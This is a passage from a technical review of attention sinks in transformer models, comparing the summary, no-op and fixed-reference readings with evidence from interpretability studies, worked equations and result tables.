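In a small enough model, researchers can trace the information to the first position. *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, includes a study of a transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. The model has three layers with two heads each, uses bidirectional attention and accepts up to 40 brackets. Position zero holds a [BEGIN] token, and the classification is computed from the final vector there, as it would be from [CLS]. The model classified 99.99 percent of random strings correctly.

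A string is balanced if it has equally many opening and closing brackets and if, counting from the right, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. Let p(i) be the proportion of opening brackets between position i and the end. The first condition requires p(1) to be 0.5, and the second requires every p(i) to be at most 0.5. Both strings below meet the first condition, but the second string fails the second condition at position 4.

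| Position i | Balanced string | p(i) | Unbalanced string | p(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 0.50 | ( | 0.50 |
| 2 | ( | 0.40 | ) | 0.40 |
| 3 | ) | 0.25 | ) | 0.50 |
| 4 | ( | 0.33 | ( | 0.67 |
| 5 | ) | 0.00 | ( | 0.50 |
| 6 | ) | 0.00 | ) | 0.00 |

Head 0.0, the first head of the first layer when counting from zero, does the counting. At each position it spreads its attention roughly evenly over the brackets from there to the end. An opening bracket contributes a vector u, and a closing bracket contributes nearly the opposite vector, −u. The head's output is therefore about

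o(i) = p(i)·u − (1 − p(i))·u = (2p(i) − 1)·u

At position 4 this gives −u/3 for the balanced string and u/3 for the unbalanced one. The feed-forward networks of the first two layers then turn these amounts into yes-or-no results. At every position they record whether p(i) is too high. At position 1 they also record whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening bracket.

Three heads bring two results to position zero. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count from position 1. Head 2.1 attends from position zero to positions where p(i) is too high, so its output indicates whether any position failed. The classifier then combines the two results.

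Redwood Research tested this account by swapping activations between strings. The researchers replaced the output of each of the three heads with its output on another string that gave the same result on that head's test, and replaced every other direct input to the classifier with its value on a random string. On a scale where the intact model scores 100 percent and randomly shuffled outputs score 0, the altered model scored 93 percent. When they also specified how these heads get their inputs, the score fell to 72 percent. The model's loss was then 1.22, worse than the 0.57 it would get by always predicting a 26 percent chance that a string is balanced, which is the base rate. The evidence for the last step into position zero is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the details of the counting.

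The first position in the classifier clearly gathers information about the whole sequence, but it receives only the results of two tests, not a general description of the string. Other positions do the counting and most of the checking. The first position also doesn't broadcast what it receives to the other positions, because the model ends once the results arrive.

### From heavy attention to aggregation

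Developers do not normally train a language model to classify text from its BOS token, so those who think the token summarises the input have to argue from the attention it receives. Similar arguments appear in work on other kinds of transformer.

Hou, Akcicek and colleagues (2025) make this argument explicitly in *Depth-Sequence Transformer (DST) for Segment-Specific ICA Calcification Mapping on Non-Contrast CT*. Their model processes a CT scan as a sequence of slices. To test it on a public set of chest scans with three diagnostic classes, they added a [CLS] token and classified each scan from the token's final vector. They justify this choice by citing the attention sink in large language models, and conclude that [CLS] is a natural aggregator of global information. But they trained the whole model to classify scans from that vector, which is enough to explain why it would hold global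 information. The model's good results therefore do not test whether the attention sink makes [CLS] a natural aggregator.

*BtsPruner* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about image tokens. It examines one example in the vision encoder of LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images. In layer 9, image tokens attend mainly to nearby or related regions. By layer 17, many of them attend to the same few tokens, and the paper calls one of these, token 284, a "global representative token". The paper bases this label on the attention that the token receives and does not examine what the token's vector contains.

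*ResFormer* (2025) applies the account of [CLS] to DeepSeek as well as BERT. It describes a token at the start of the input that attends to all other tokens in every layer and so summarises the text. But DeepSeek's language models are causal, so a token at the start could attend only to itself.

The literature also describes the same tokens in conflicting ways. The survey by Su and colleagues classifies [CLS] and BERT's separator token, [SEP], as both sinks and global aggregators. *ASAP* (2026) says that heavily attended background patches in vision transformers aggregate global features, but also that the sink is semantically uninformative. One can partly reconcile these statements by distinguishing a token's own content from what its vector holds. A patch of blank wall has little content, but its vector may hold a great deal of information after several layers. The survey's classification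 is still inconsistent, because its definition of a sink excludes any token that passes on a summary.

The word "global" adds to the confusion. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) calls the sink's value vector a global signal in models that process video, audio and text, because attention adds roughly the same vector to the output at every token. That vector need not contain anything collected from the input. In terms of the equation, this is closer to the reference reading than to the summary reading.

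A large a implies that position zero summarises the text only if that position collected information from the text in an earlier layer and v0 varies with that information. A causal mask prevents position zero from collecting this information. A fine-tuned [CLS] vector must vary between texts, because otherwise the classifier would give every text the same label. A BOS token's vector does not have to vary, and in Llama 2 the normalised vector at the first position is nearly constant.

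Brunner and colleagues show that the weight on the first position need not affect the head's output, although this view also assumes that it does. If a text has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries (64 in BERT), different sets of weights can give the same output. For example, if four tokens have the value vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do the weights 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, although the first token's weight is four times as large in the first set.

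Brunner and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the weights that does not affect the output and call the remainder effective attention. A token whose value vector is zero has zero effective attention, however large its original weight. In one head of BERT's fourth layer, on a passage about the children of military families, the heavy attention to [CLS] and [SEP] disappeared after this correction. Brunner and colleagues caution against drawing general conclusions from this single example.

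## The view that attending to the first position lets a head do nothing

On the no-op reading, the first position's value vector, v0, is close to zero, and a head attends heavily to that position to output almost nothing wherever the head's function does not apply. The first position needs no information about the text for this, so the reading is compatible with a causal mask.

### A harmless place for spare attention

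Many heads have a function that applies to only a few tokens. One head in BERT, for instance, links direct objects to their verbs. Most words are not direct objects, but the softmax still makes the head's attention weights sum to one at each of them. If the head spread that weight over the text, it would add an average of irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. The head can avoid this by attending to a position whose value vector is close to zero, because the term a·v0 is then small for any a.

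A head can also produce no output if v0 cancels the other value vectors, but heavy attention leaves little room for that. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a limit on the length of v0. Suppose that the head's output is no longer than δ and that no value vector is longer than V. Then

‖v0‖ ≤ (δ + (1 − a) · V) / a

If V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the limit on the length of v0 is 1.1 when a = 0.5, which is no restriction. The limit falls to 0.31 when a = 0.8 and to 0.11 when a = 0.95. A head that attends almost entirely to the first position and outputs almost nothing must therefore have a short v0. Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head to output zero for half of its inputs and to reproduce the other half. In the runs they tested, when the head had to output zero, it learned to attend to one token with a value vector near zero, rather than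 making longer vectors cancel out.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a causal head to attend to the first position in order to do nothing. Each input starts with a BOS token and has one trigger token at a random later position, and all tokens after BOS carry random content. The head must output the average of the tokens from position 1 up to the trigger when it is at the trigger, and zero everywhere else. As the worst-case error of a one-layer model approaches zero, its attention weight on BOS approaches 1 at all non-trigger positions, except on a vanishing share of inputs.

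The proof is by contradiction. If an ordinary token kept a fixed share of the weight while the output stayed near zero, the value matrix would have to shrink that token's content to almost nothing. But the head uses the same value matrix at the trigger, so it could no longer output the average there. The sink is necessary because the head must sometimes produce an output; otherwise, its value matrix could be all zeros. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. The result also depends on the softmax, since an attention function whose weights don't have to sum to one can solve the task with no weight on BOS.

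### The separator test in BERT

Clark and colleagues proposed the no-op explanation in 2019, for BERT's separator token rather than the first position. They doubted that the separator collects information for other heads, because it attends almost entirely to itself and the other separator.

Clark and colleagues found another reason for doubt in heads with a recognisable function. In head 10 of layer 8, direct objects attend to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. They suggested that a head attends to the separator when the head's function does not apply.

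They then measured how much BERT's loss on predicting masked words would change with each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes heavy, the gradients for that attention were very small, so attending slightly more or less to the separator would barely have changed BERT's predictions.

This test supports the no-op explanation but cannot establish it. If L is the loss, the gradient for a single weight is

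∂L/∂w(i, j) = v(j) · ∂L/∂o(i)

The gradient is small when the separator's value vector v(j) is short, but also when later layers are insensitive to that vector's direction. It also treats each weight as free to change on its own, whereas under the softmax any weight that leaves the separator goes to other tokens, whose value vectors may do harm. Clark and colleagues did not report a separate gradient for [CLS], which receives much of the attention in BERT's early layers, so their test does not show what the heads in those layers get from the first position.

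### Short value vectors

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) measured value vectors in causal language models. They call the short value vector of a heavily attended token a "value-state drain". They measured each vector after applying the head's output matrix, so its length reflects what would reach the residual stream. On the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the BOS token's value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B were much shorter on average than those of the other tokens.

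A short vector can still matter when a large weight multiplies it. If v0 is a tenth as long as an ordinary value vector and a = 0.9, the first position contributes as much as an ordinary token with a weight of 0.09. Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether two Qwen3 models need v0 at all. After each model had processed a prompt, the researchers set the first token's value vectors to zero and measured the average score on nine benchmarks. In one version they zeroed the vectors in every head, and in the other only in heads whose average weight on the first position was above 0.75.

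| Model | Unaltered | v0 = 0 in heads above 0.75 | v0 = 0 in all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 70.36 | 70.38 | 64.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.91 | 67.09 | 65.90 |

Removing v0 in the heads that attend most to the first position did no harm, as the no-op reading predicts. Fu and colleagues also call the loss from changing all heads negligible, but the smaller model lost more than six points. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 75.4 to 50.3, while its score on school mathematics problems hardly changed. Some heads that attend less to the first position on average therefore do get something useful from it.

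Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of head in vision transformers, which have bidirectional attention. In DINOv2 Giant, they compared the value vector of each heavily attended token with those of ordinary tokens. One group of these sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. Another group, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length, and the heads attending to them added nearly the same vector to every token.

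They then altered the sinks with short value vectors. Setting a sink's value vector to zero, or replacing it with another sink's, hardly changed the model's final description of the image. Giving the sink an ordinary token's value vector, or blocking attention to the sink, changed the description considerably. Such heads seem to depend on having a token to attend to whose value is negligible. In the early layers of DINOv2 Giant, [CLS] usually receives the most attention, so some of the attention to [CLS] may be a no-op.

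### Heads that switch on and off

The clearest example in a language model is a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, first described in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024). When the previous token is an apostrophe, as it is for the "m" in "I'm", the head attends to that apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to BOS.

The head can do this because of how Gemma encodes position. The model rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, and some pairs rotate much faster than others. The fast pairs make the score sensitive to small differences in distance, so the head can detect an apostrophe exactly one position back. The slow pairs change little with distance, and *Round and Round We Go!* suggests that the head uses them to attend to BOS from anywhere in the text.

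Barbero and colleagues later measured the head's value vectors and found that the vector for BOS was the shortest and the vector for the apostrophe was the longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere, which they compare to an if-else statement. Because this head is in the first layer, its v0 comes directly from the BOS token's embedding and is the same for every text.

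Other heads are active or dormant depending on the type of text. Guo and colleagues call a head active when it adds substantially to the residual stream and dormant when it does not. They studied head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, counting both from zero. The head put most of its attention on the first position in Wikipedia articles, but attended to many different tokens in computer code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero markedly raised the model's loss on code but hardly changed its loss on Wikipedia. The researchers found similar behaviour in many other heads, though the conditions that activate those heads are harder to describe.

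A head with a high average weight on the first position may therefore still be useful, because it may be active on another kind of text. Gu and colleagues, however, found that the type of text had a negligible effect on the sink rate across 17 types. Single heads could still change their behaviour with the text if different heads are dormant on different texts.

### How heads learn to switch off

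Guo and colleagues reproduced this switching in a one-layer transformer with a single head, trained on strings of characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one depends only on the current character, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. The exceptions are three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space. After a trigger, the string repeats the character before the trigger, so "at" continues with "a".

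The trained head attended to the previous character at triggers and to the BOS token everywhere else. BOS had the shortest value vector. Without the head, the model could no longer copy, but it predicted ordinary characters as well as before. It could still copy to some extent without the feed-forward network, but its predictions of ordinary characters were little better than chance.

The model had nearly mastered both tasks after 1,000 training steps, but its attention to BOS kept growing and the BOS value vector, v0, kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues argue that the two changes reinforce each other. At ordinary characters, any contribution from the head makes the prediction worse. If v0 is already harmless, training reduces the error by moving more attention to BOS. As that attention grows, v0 affects the output more, so making v0 harmless reduces the error more.

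They analysed this in a simplified model in which BOS has a score s and the other n tokens each score 0, so that

a = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

They prove that when a harmless v0 is held fixed, s grows like half the logarithm of the training time. The weight a therefore keeps rising towards 1, but more and more slowly.

If v0 can also change, the error is lowest when v0 cancels what the other tokens still contribute, which is possible at any value of a. The best solution therefore does not require heavy attention to BOS, although Guo and colleagues note that the models they trained did end up with it. A possible reason for the difference is that the analysis keeps the mix of characters constant, while in real text the other tokens' contribution varies from position to position. A fixed v0 cannot fully cancel a contribution that varies, but a larger a reduces it at every position.

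The same pattern appeared during the training of OLMo 7B, an open language model with released checkpoints up to about step 449,000. Guo and colleagues ran their two sentences about summer and winter through successive checkpoints. In layer 24, the first token and the full stop were both sinks. Their combined share of the attention rose quickly and then stayed between 90 and 100 percent, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. OLMo has no BOS token, so the sink at the first position was an ordinary word. This evidence comes from one prompt and one layer. It shows that the two changes happened together, but doesn't test whether each causes the other.

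### Why switching off may be useful

Barbero and colleagues argue that heads need to be off much of the time because repeated averaging makes token vectors alike. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 3 and 6, and each layer uses a causal mask and replaces each token's value with the equally weighted average of its own value and all earlier ones. After one layer the values are 0, 1.5 and 3, and after two layers they are 0, 0.75 and 1.5. Each layer halves the difference between the last two tokens. Real transformers add the average to the existing vector and then apply a feed-forward network, which slows the process.

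Barbero and colleagues use "over-mixing" for the harmful form of this. It can arise from depth, as many layers pull all the vectors towards their average, or from length, as the vectors at the last two positions become almost identical when the input grows. The two effects are related, because if the combined distance of all vectors from their average is below Δ/2, the last two vectors differ by less than Δ.

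To measure mixing, they ask how much a small change to one token at the input can affect another token's vector after L layers. Write xᵢ(0) for the vector with which token i enters the model and xⱼ(L) for the vector at position j after the last layer. Their bound is

‖∂xⱼ(L)/∂xᵢ(0)‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ b_L(j, k_{L−1}) · … · b₂(k₂, k₁) · b₁(k₁, i)

The sum runs over every path by which information can travel from i to j, with one step per layer. C limits how much any layer can amplify a change. b(p, q) is the total weight that the heads at position p put on position q, plus 1 if p and q are the same position. The 1 is added because the residual stream carries each vector forward. The theorem as printed has 1/H instead of 1, where H is the number of heads, but the proof gives 1. The bound means that one token can strongly affect another only if there are paths between them with large attention weights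 at every step.

Attention to the first position weakens these paths. Under a causal mask, the first position receives no information from later tokens, so no path from a later token can pass through it. In a model with ten layers, one head per layer and the same a everywhere, the bounds for all starting tokens after the first add up to (2 − a)¹⁰, leaving out the factor Cᴸ. This sum is 1,024 for a = 0 and about 6.2 for a = 0.8.

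The bound is an upper limit, so it guarantees that sinks restrict mixing but not that a model without them would mix too much. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would change them too. More layers or more heads raise the total in this example, which supports Barbero and colleagues' prediction that larger models should have stronger sinks. They also predict stronger sinks for longer inputs, but the formula gives less support for this. A longer text has more paths, but the softmax divides the same total weight among more tokens, so the sum in the example does not depend on length. For this prediction they also rely on earlier work showing that attention cannot stay sharply focused as inputs grow.

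### Evidence on over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues first tested the idea on Gemma 7B with a short passage about Shakespeare. They changed "greatest" to "best", which keeps the number of tokens the same, and measured how much the vectors changed at every position and layer. The effect was limited with the BOS token, but when they removed it, the change spread much more strongly to other tokens. The four heads they show also distributed their attention more evenly without the BOS token.

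In another test, they gave Gemma longer and longer lists of numbers to add up. The final vectors stayed considerably further from their average with BOS than without it, and this difference grew with the length of the list.

These results fit the theory, but removing BOS may also disrupt the model in other ways. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with BOS always in the first position, removing the token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on BOS as heavily, some of the extra spread could occur because the model no longer works properly.

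Their training experiments avoid this problem. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts, keeping the number of tokens per step the same. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and the sink rate rose with length until it levelled off. All the models reached a similar loss. This is good evidence that length matters, but over-mixing across layers is not the only possible reason. A longer text also contains more tokens irrelevant to any one head, so the simpler argument about spare attention predicts the same trend.

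Larger Llama 3.1 models also have more sinks. Barbero and colleagues measured the sink rate on the first 64 tokens of 170 texts, using a threshold of 0.8. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate | Heads below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% | about 1,360 |
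| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% | about 3,500 |

The largest model has the highest sink rate, but it also has more than six times as many heads below the threshold as the smallest. Depth, the number of heads and the width of the vectors increase together in this family, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison which of them matters.

The trend may not hold for other models. Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found that larger models had clearly more sinks in only one, Pythia. Under their lower threshold, nearly every head in Llama 3 8B already counts as a sink, so the measure had almost no room to rise in some families.

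### Attending to oneself instead

In May 2026, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues pointed out a gap in the over-mixing argument in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*. Preventing over-mixing does not by itself require attention to the first position, because a head also stops mixing if every token attends only to itself. All the weight then lies on the diagonal of the grid of attention weights. The head's output at each position is that token's own value vector, so the head acts like a small feed-forward layer. In Barbero and colleagues' bound, such a head adds nothing to any path between two different tokens.

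Súkeník and colleagues counted the diagonal heads in trained models, meaning those with at least 40 percent of their attention on the diagonal. These made up 6 percent of heads in GPT-2 Medium, 9.5 percent in Gemma 7B and 0.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama figure is low partly because most of that model's heads are sinks. Diagonal heads make up more than a tenth of the heads that aren't sinks. *Round and Round We Go!* had already described diagonal heads in Gemma 7B without finding a purpose for them, and suggested that they might be a training "bug".

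Súkeník and colleagues also examined whether denser attention makes tokens more alike. They proved that it need not, because a suitable value matrix can push the vectors apart. They also checked trained heads in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-2 XL and Mistral 7B. About half met a condition under which denser attention makes tokens more similar, and only a few met the condition for the opposite effect. These results suggest that the premise of the over-mixing argument usually holds in practice.

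If both patterns prevent mixing, something else must explain why sinks are so much more common. One difference is that only a sink makes the head's output zero. A diagonal head still adds the token's own value vector, which may be useful or interfere with later predictions. Súkeník and colleagues prove that a head must attend fully to BOS if it has to output exactly zero at some tokens and copy earlier tokens at others. The proof assumes that the BOS value vector is zero and requires the token vectors to meet certain geometric conditions, which they found to hold in trained models. It does not need Ran-Milo's assumption that any two tokens found together anywhere in a text can also occur at positions 2 and 3.

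The other difference is the size of the weights each pattern needs. To make every token attend to BOS (a sink), the query and key matrices only have to make one key score highly with all queries. To make every token attend to itself (a diagonal pattern), they have to distinguish each token from all the others. Súkeník and colleagues compare the two for a text of N tokens whose vectors are all at right angles. They measure the size of the weights by the sum of the singular values of the combined query and key matrix, which weight decay penalises. If κ is the scale needed for sharp attention, this sum is κ√N for a sink and κN for a diagonal pattern. With 100 tokens, that is 10κ against 100κ.

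They also compared the total cost of each pattern in single transformer blocks trained on a copying task. Beyond 100 tokens, the cost of the diagonal solution grew almost in proportion to the length of the text, while that of the sink solution hardly grew. A diagonal head can still have a lower cost when its output is useful, because a model that uses a sink has to produce the same update in its feed-forward network.

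This account fits the finding that, up to a point, stronger weight decay produced more sinks in Gu and colleagues' small models. But weight decay cannot be the only cause, because 15 percent of the heads still had a sink on the first token without it, compared with 18 percent at the default setting.

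## The view that the first position is a fixed reference signal

On the reference reading, the first position's value vector, v0, is the same for every text but not negligible. It therefore contains no information about the text, but a head can still use it to convey information about the whole sequence, because the weight a on the first position depends on every other token the head can attend to. Both this reading and the no-op reading are compatible with a causal mask.

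### How a fixed vector can carry information

Let s₀ be the score of the first position and sⱼ the score of another position j. Rearranging the softmax formula gives

1/a − 1 = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − s₀)

The right-hand side adds up how well each of the other tokens matches the query, relative to the first position. It depends on everything the receiving position can attend to, but a alone is enough to calculate it. The first position supplies only a score for comparison and a vector that carries the result, so it needs no information about the other tokens.

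Later layers have to recover a from the head's output, o = a·v0 + (1 − a)·m. This is easy if v0 has a non-zero entry where all the other value vectors have a zero. For example, if v0 = (0, 1) and every other value vector has the form (y, 0), the second entry of the output is exactly a. If the other vectors also have a component along v0, that component varies with the text and makes a harder to recover accurately.

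### Counting with one head

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) used this principle to show how a transformer can count. They designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. One operation selects the positions that each position attends to, another averages the values at those positions, and others act on each position separately, like a feed-forward network.

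Averaging alone cannot count. If a head at the letter "a" attends only to other a's, it averages identical values, and the result is the same for two a's as for twenty. The RASP program solves this by always including the BOS token:

1. The head attends equally to BOS and to the w tokens that match the current one, so each gets a weight of 1/(1 + w).
2. The value is 1 at BOS and 0 everywhere else, so the head outputs x = 1/(1 + w).
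3. The feed-forward network recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1.

In the equation, v0 = 1 and m = 0, so the output is a. In the string "§aabbaabb", where § is the BOS token, the head at any "a" attends to § and to the four a's with a weight of 0.2 each. It outputs x = 0.2, and 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, the number of a's.

Weiss and colleagues then tested whether training finds this solution. They trained transformers with one layer and one head on 50,000 random strings of up to 100 letters, with the correct counts as the only target. The best of four models reached 100 percent accuracy on new strings. On "§aabbaabb", it attended to the first position and the matching letters, as the program does. This is good evidence that a trained head can use the first position as a reference, at least when the task is to count.

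The counts in this test were small. With 26 letters, a given letter in a string of 100 appears about four times on average. Larger counts are harder to read because x changes less as w grows. It falls from 0.200 to 0.167 when w rises from 4 to 5, but only from 0.0196 to 0.0192 when w rises from 50 to 51.

For some harder tasks, such as sorting, Weiss and colleagues also trained models with an extra penalty for attention patterns that differed from those of their programs. These models reached at least 99 percent accuracy, and their attention patterns resembled those of the programs. These results show that a transformer can carry out the programs, but not that it would learn them from the task alone.

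A head can count this way and still have a strong attention sink. If the first position's score is 2 higher than a matching token's, then 1/a − 1 = w·e⁻², so a is 0.88 for one match and 0.65 for four. The feed-forward network only has to account for the constant factor e⁻².

The count does not require a non-zero v0 either. If the value is 0 at BOS and 1 at the matching tokens, the output is w/(1 + w), or 0.8 for four matches, and the count can still be recovered. Here the information is in the second term of the equation, and the first position only takes up weight. Establishing the reference reading therefore requires checking a head's value vectors as well as showing that it counts.

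Clark and colleagues interpreted attention to separators in BERT as a no-op. Weiss and colleagues offer counting as an additional explanation. They suggest that a separator gives heads a fixed signal from a neutral position, but they did not test this in BERT.

### Counting without a BOS token

Without BOS, the first position holds an ordinary token, which may be one of the tokens being counted. The RASP program therefore needs a second head to check whether the first token matches the current one. In "aabbaabb", the first head at an "a" attends to all four a's, one of which is in the first position. It outputs 0.25, which gives 1/0.25 − 1 = 3, and the second head adds 1 because the first token matches, for a total of 4. At a "b", the first head attends to the first position and the four b's. It outputs 0.2, which gives 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, and the second head adds nothing.

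The experiments support this account. Without a BOS token, models with two heads averaged 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 91.9 percent for models with one head. A single head can still count fairly well without a neutral position, but less reliably than two heads.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. The compiler requires a BOS token in every input because the transformer's heads need one to implement arbitrary attention patterns. It turns the counting operation into one attention layer followed by one feed-forward network.

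One of the compiled programs sorts numbers by counting. For each number in the input, it counts how many numbers, including that one, are no larger. With the input 3, 1, 2, the count for 3 is three, so x = 0.25 and its place in the sorted list is 1/0.25 − 1 = 3. The count for 1 is one, so x = 0.5 and its place is 1. A head in the next layer then moves each number to its place.

Lindner and colleagues set the weights with hand-written rules instead of training, and left out normalisation. They note that their models may not be realistic. The compiled models show that a transformer can use BOS as a reference for counting within a longer computation, but they are not evidence about what trained language models do.

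### Position from uniform attention

The same method gives the length of a text. If a head attends equally to all n positions, and the values are 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, it outputs 1/n. Weiss and colleagues define length in RASP as the inverse of this output.

Under a causal mask, 1/x − 1 is the position of the receiving token. Position i can attend to i + 1 positions, so with equal weights the start token receives x = 1/(i + 1), and 1/x − 1 = i. In the earlier example of a start token followed by "the", "cat" and "slept", the weights on the start token were 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, which give positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. A causal model with no other information about position could use such a head to work out each token's position.

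Position in turn provides a second way to count. A head that attends equally to all tokens so far can measure what proportion are opening brackets, as the counting head in Redwood Research's bracket classifier did for the tokens to its right. Multiplying this proportion by the number of tokens gives the count, so after "(()", two thirds of three tokens gives 2. Weiss and colleagues use this method in their programs for checking brackets.

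### How far the counting results extend

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, also studied models that count how often each token appears, and found two strategies in trained models. In relation-based counting, the model compares tokens with each other directly, as the RASP program does. In inventory-based counting, it keeps a combined record of all the tokens and then extracts the count it needs. The strategies divide the work differently between attention and the feed-forward network. A head that attends to BOS is therefore one solution among several, and small changes to the architecture affect which one a model can learn.

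The final version of *Counting in Small Transformers*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, reports that softmax attention combined with a BOS token makes counting more robust when the token vectors have comparatively few dimensions. With few dimensions, the vectors of a large vocabulary cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a query for one token partly matches others. Suppose four matching tokens each get the same weight as BOS, while 100 other tokens each get 1 percent of that weight. The sum in the formula is then 4 + 1, so the model counts 5 tokens instead of 4.

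Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can Transformers Count to n?* that how hard basic counting tasks are changes sharply depending on how vector length compares with vocabulary size. Large language models usually have many more tokens in their vocabulary than entries in their vectors. The exact counts in Weiss and colleagues' models, which had 26 letters and vectors of 256 entries, are therefore weak evidence of how well a language model could count its own tokens in this way.

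### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed example from a deployed model involves a newline instead of the first token. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains. In one prompt with lines of up to about 50 characters, the last line has 42 and the next word is "aluminum". The word and its full stop would need ten more characters, so the model predicts a newline.

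Several heads in the first layer jointly estimate the number of characters in the line. At the start of a line, each head puts all its attention on the previous newline. After a certain number of tokens, which differs between heads, it starts to spread its attention over recent tokens, and further into the line it stops attending to the newline. The weight on the newline therefore shows roughly how long the line is so far.

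Gurnee and colleagues describe one of these heads, L0H1, in detail:

| Attention to the newline | What this implies | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | The line has at most about 3 tokens | Towards 5–20 characters, and away from 30–80 |
| Some of it | The line has about 4 to 8 tokens | A mixture of the two other outputs |
| None of it | The line has about 8 tokens or more | Towards about 40 characters, adjusted for token length |

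The head shifts its estimate towards 10–35 characters if the tokens it attends to are shorter than average, and upwards if they are longer.

This closely matches the reference reading, with the newline in place of the first position. The newline's value vector stands for a short line, m stands for a longer one, and the weight on the newline sets how the two are mixed. The newline's vector can stay the same because the information about length comes from the weight.

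A single head covers only part of the line. L0H1 stops attending to the newline after about eight tokens, so its attention weight does not distinguish a line of 10 tokens from one of 20. Other heads stop attending to the newline earlier or later, so together they cover more of the line. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

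Gurnee and colleagues also give a simplified model with a single head, in which the newline's value vector is zero. Each token since the newline gets a fixed weight α, and its value is its length in characters. With α = 0.05 and three tokens of 4, 3 and 5 characters, the newline keeps a weight of 0.85 and the output is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which is proportional to the number of characters. This model is closer to the no-op reading, since only the second term of the equation contributes. The real heads, however, write a substantial vector when they attend to the newline.

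Two sets of experiments link this mechanism to the model's behaviour. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that represents the character count, the model's loss rose considerably only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the represented count with a different one changed whether the model started a new line.

The second set targeted the attention. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew part of these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character insertions, and most left the newline as the top prediction. Insertions that drew more attention away from the earlier newline also tended to cause a larger drop in the predicted probability of a new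 one. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if the model relies on attention to the newline for its count.

The sink in this study is a newline, not the first token. The results show that a deployed model can use a sink as a reference, but not that it uses its BOS token this way. A newline is also more useful for this task because the count restarts on each line.

A newline in the middle of a text can also hold information about what came before it. Gurnee and colleagues found that newlines in Claude 3.5 Haiku represent the width of the line they end. Another group of heads attends to the newline when the current line is nearly that long, and signals that the end of the line is close. The same token can therefore be a fixed reference for some heads and a source of information for others.

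### A constant push

In the counting examples, a varies and later layers use the variation. If a is nearly the same at every position, a·v0 adds almost the same vector everywhere, like a bias (a learned constant that a layer adds to its output).

Yoo and colleagues use this idea to explain sinks in models that process video, audio and text. They divide a head's output into the contributions from the sinks and from all other tokens, and describe the first part as a shared bias. With a single sink at the first position, these parts are the two terms of the equation for o.

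Such a division is possible for any head and any token, so it does not show that the model uses the bias. It also does not distinguish the reference reading from the summary reading, because every receiving position in a text gets the same v0, even if v0 describes that text. Showing that v0 is a fixed reference requires comparing it across texts.

Yoo and colleagues tested whether the direction of the sink's value vector, v0, matters by rotating the outputs of heads in Qwen2.5-Omni. For each output at an ordinary token, they calculated its component along v0, added it to the output again and rescaled the result to the output's original length. If the output is (1, 1) and v0 is (0, 2), the component along v0 is (0, 1). Adding it gives (1, 2), and rescaling gives about (0.63, 1.26), which points closer to the direction of v0 than the original output did.

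The table shows the effect on AVHBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model confuses what it hears with what it sees.

| Task | Unaltered, % | With rotation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting false visual details suggested by the audio | 80.11 | 80.81 |
| Resisting false sounds suggested by the video | 75.41 | 75.72 |
| Judging whether audio and video match | 59.87 | 60.50 |

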